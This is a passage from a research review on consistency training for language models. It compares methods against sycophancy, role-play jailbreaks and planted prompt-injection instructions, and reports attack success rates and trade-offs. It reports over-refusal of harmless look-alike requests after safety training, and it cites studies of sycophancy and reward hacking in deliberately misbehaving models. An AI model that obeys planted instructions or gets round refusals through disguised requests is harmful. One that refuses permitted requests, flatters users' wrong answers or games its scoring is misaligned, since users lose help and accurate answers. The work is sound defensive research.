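The alternatives were DPO, which trained the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one, and supervised fine-tuning on stale answers from OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer. The second is its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, with no cue in the prompt.

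| Model | Untrained | Stale answers | DPO | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.8% / 52.8% | 72.0% / 60.9% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 70.3% / 77.3% | 71.9% / 77.2% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 64.0% / 65.3% | 66.1% / 65.3% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
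| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 81.4% / 66.4% | 73.0% / 89.6% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

Training for output consistency preserved or slightly raised the knowledge score of every Gemma model and lowered Flash's by 1.2 points. Training on stale answers lowered the scores of four of the five models, though the drop for Gemma 3 4B was within the margin of error. Flash's score fell by 24 points, and it followed users' wrong answers more often than before.

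A model can lose knowledge when trained on another model's answers, even if the other model is stronger. Gemma 2 2B lost 8 points after training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably knew more than it did. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5's answers were also worse targets for Llama than Llama's own. Models can also lose knowledge without training on unfamiliar answers. Activation consistency has no target answers, but it still lowered the scores of Gemma 2 2B and Flash by about 2.5 points each.

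### Refusals of harmless requests

The same methods can train a model to resist jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model carries it out. Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests with role-play and other techniques, and kept the 830 to 1,330 examples per model in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The stale answers now came from the previous generation of Google's models, which for Gemini 2.5 Flash was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

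They then measured attack success on two sets of jailbreaks and counted how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 95% intervals for the harmless requests.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
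|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% (82.6–95.3) | 98.1% (95.2–100) |
| Stale answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% (74.4–90.7) | 87.5% (80.8–93.3) |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% (75.6–90.7) | 63.8% (54.3–72.4) |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% (73.3–89.5) | 95.2% (90.4–99.0) |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% (68.6–86.0) | 73.1% (64.4–81.7) |

Output consistency almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but Flash then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The intervals before and after training are too far apart for chance to explain that loss. The drop on XSTest is ten requests and is less certain. Activation consistency caused no clear loss on either set, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded. Few ordinary users write requests like these, so a much smaller share of all conversations would be affected.

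The likely cause is that every target answer was a refusal, which made this another one-sided training set. Developers normally include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding them to solve the problem.

Fresh answers had no consistent advantage over stale ones. On WildJailbreak, Flash answered more harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals than after training on its own. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, answered 89.4% after training on fresh refusals and 69.9% after training on stale ones. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a model only one generation older may not be outdated enough for its answers to do much damage.

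Training Flash on about a thousand refusals it had written itself may also have lowered its general knowledge. It scored 85.4% on MMLU after this training, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiment, though the two tests may not be comparable.

Activation consistency may be more robust than output consistency to jailbreaks from attackers who adapt to the model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found this in tests on five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*.

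### What adversarial training does to borderline requests

Latent adversarial training attacks the network's internal activations instead of the text. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compute a refusal signal, the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. During training they subtract part of this signal from the activations for harmful requests, as a successful jailbreak would, and teach the model to refuse anyway.

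This can lead to too many refusals. Suppose the signal averages 0 for ordinary requests, 3 for harmless look-alikes and 8 for harmful requests, and the model refuses anything above 5. If an attack subtracts 6, the average signal for harmful requests drops to 2. To refuse them, the model must become sensitive to weaker signals, and it may then also refuse the look-alikes at 3.

Yi and colleagues tested models on 130 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them, and versions trained with three earlier latent methods refused between 29.2% and 44.6%. The version trained with their own method, which attacks only the most stable parts of the signal and corrects the activations when the model is used, still refused 26.2%. All these versions scored within half a point of the original model's 62.6% on MMLU.

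The model's activations support this explanation. Before training, the look-alikes clustered with ordinary harmless requests. Afterwards, harmful and harmless requests were easier to tell apart, but the look-alikes had moved into the region between them. Yi and colleagues push such requests back toward the harmless cluster when the model is in use. This lowered refusals of look-alikes from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma-7B and from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral-7B, though before training the models had refused only 13.1% and 22.5%. On Mistral it also let more attacks through.

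Other evidence conflicts with part of this account. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to Llama 2 7B. After training, two directions in the activations accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, up from about 54% in the original model. This greater concentration fits a sharper distinction, but when they projected the activations onto two dimensions, the harmful and harmless requests looked less separate than before. They used a different attack, examined only four layers and did not test look-alikes, so the shift that Yi and colleagues found may be specific to their kind of training.

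### Training on answers as the model writes them

Even training on the model's own answers has a drawback if the developer collects them once and never updates them. The model learns to continue good answers, but in use it must continue whatever it has just written, including a bad opening. Supervised fine-tuning also gives every token equal weight, although only a few decide whether the model follows the cue. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a copy instructed to refuse harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of their answers and much less after the thirtieth.

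On-policy distillation trains the model on answers it is writing at that moment. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy scores each token of that answer as a continuation of the clean prompt. If $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, its score is

$$A_t = \log p_0(z_t \mid \text{clean}, z_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(z_t \mid \text{wrapped}, z_{<t}),$$

and training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the untrusted text asks the model to end its answer about biodiversity with a sentence about winter. If the model gives the first word of that sentence a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gives it 1%, the score is −3.9. For the words about biodiversity, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the score is close to zero, so training barely changes how the model writes them. RAISED, which produced very little output drift on Gemma, compares probabilities in a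 similar way but uses recorded episodes.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, used this method to train Qwen3.6-27B to ignore planted instructions. The table compares the method with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, which here rewards whole answers that ignore the planted instruction. The clean average covers seven benchmarks, including AgentDojo.

| Training | Clean average | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, adaptive attacker |
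|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 92.8% | 26.7% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 88.5% | 92.8% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 83.1% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 88.1% | 90.7% | 4.7% | 9.0% |

The adaptive attacker worked on text tasks rather than tool use, but the results show that much stronger protection doesn't have to lower average performance on clean inputs. SecOPD lost 2 points on AgentDojo, while GRPO lost 10.

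Training can introduce new faults even when the average score does not fall. SecOPD raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 92.7% to 94.3%. Peng and colleagues examined 46 problems that the undefended model had solved but the defended model was marked as getting wrong. Only four of these failures came from wrong reasoning. In 20 cases the defended model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in ten it had stopped before finishing. The other 12 answers were correct, but the scoring program had not recognized them.

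Their method also assumes that the system marks which text is trusted, and that the agent should not follow instructions in any other text. They did not test it on AgentDyn, where such a strict boundary had lowered the utility of Heads of Security.

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, using the same prompts throughout. The frozen copy received a private instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The table averages the results over the five models.

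| Source of the target answers | Reasoning and programming score | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.3% | 54.1% | 0.3% |
| A larger model, fixed | 63.8% | 41.3% | 1.8% |
| The model itself, fixed | 64.8% | 17.2% | 17.7% |
| The model itself, on-policy | 67.9% | 12.5% | 11.3% |

Training on another model's answers lowered the reasoning score by 4.5 points. Using the model's own fixed answers recovered only 1 point of that, and on-policy training recovered another 3. Using fixed answers therefore accounted for more of the loss here than using another model's answers. But on-policy training did not prevent over-refusal. The on-policy version of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the five models, refused 20.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 7.6% for the version trained on fixed answers.

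In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy and fixed-answer training on the same pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. Before this training, three models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. Fixed-answer training lowered this to 11.2% and on-policy training to 8.1%, with almost no change in accuracy on questions that didn't include a user's opinion.

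The difference in side effects was much larger on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Training the model against sycophancy on its own fixed answers lowered its scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. After training against jailbreaks, the fixed-answer version scored below 10% on all three. However, that version used ten times the learning rate of the on-policy version and went through its 100 training requests nine times, so the choice of objective may explain only part of the drop.

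On-policy training is slower because the model must write new answers at every step. In the sycophancy experiment, it took about 48 hours in total, compared with 2.5 hours for training on fixed answers. Preference optimization takes less compute than on-policy training, and SCOPE's advantage over supervised fine-tuning suggests that it can also preserve more of the model's behavior. But it is not reliable, since DPO, a preference optimization method, made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic.

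### The limits of invariance

All of these consistency methods aim to make the model behave as if the cue were absent, so they preserve the original model's mistakes, as RAISED does. In one of Han and colleagues' training examples, the question is what a lighter hue in an object can lead to, and the user is confident that the answer is D. D is wrong, as is every user's answer in that dataset, but the frozen copy also chose D when given the question alone, so the target answer repeats the user's error.

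*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that such faults can grow. Africa and Mani took 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave and applied seven methods that train a model to be more consistent with itself. These methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But they reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and increased it more often. Africa and Mani argue that consistency reinforces stable faults and suppresses those that appear only under some conditions. The risk is probably lower for ordinary models, since output consistency training reduced sycophancy in all five that Irpan and colleagues tested.

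Invariance also discards whatever information the cue contained. If $P(a \mid x, c)$ is the probability that answer $a$ is right given question $x$ and cue $c$, perfect invariance loses at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a P(a\mid x,c)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a P(a\mid x)\big]$$

in accuracy compared with the ideal policy. This loss is zero only if the cue never changes which answer is most likely to be right. That may hold for a role-play story around a harmful request, but not for a user who might know something. In the earlier example with notes that are right 80% of the time, the loss is about 20 points. More training cannot reduce it, because the training goal itself is to ignore the notes.

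Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured this loss on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared output and activation consistency with two newer methods, one that matches the network's attention patterns (from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026) and one that uses reinforcement learning. The cue was a bare hint, such as "I believe the answer is B".

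All four methods made models less likely to follow correct hints as well as wrong ones. Across positions in the prompt, the following of correct hints fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the following of wrong ones. The exception was output consistency on Llama, where it fell 3.6 times as much because the training had barely reduced the following of wrong hints. Accuracy without hints fell by at most 5 points.

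The training data included correct hints in 239 of 1,213 questions. They helped little because the target was still the answer the model gave without the hint, and for Gemma that answer disagreed with the correct hint in 144 of the 239 cases. A balanced set of prompts therefore isn't enough if the targets train the model to reject correct hints.

Resistance to wrong hints also depended on where the hint appeared. Every hint in training came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, activation consistency and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

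Gupta and colleagues tried to make output consistency selective by choosing targets according to whether the hint was right, but this mostly made the model less resistant to wrong hints. The model could judge a bare hint only by its own knowledge. It also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for the reasoning that helped the Qwen models in Lee's experiments.
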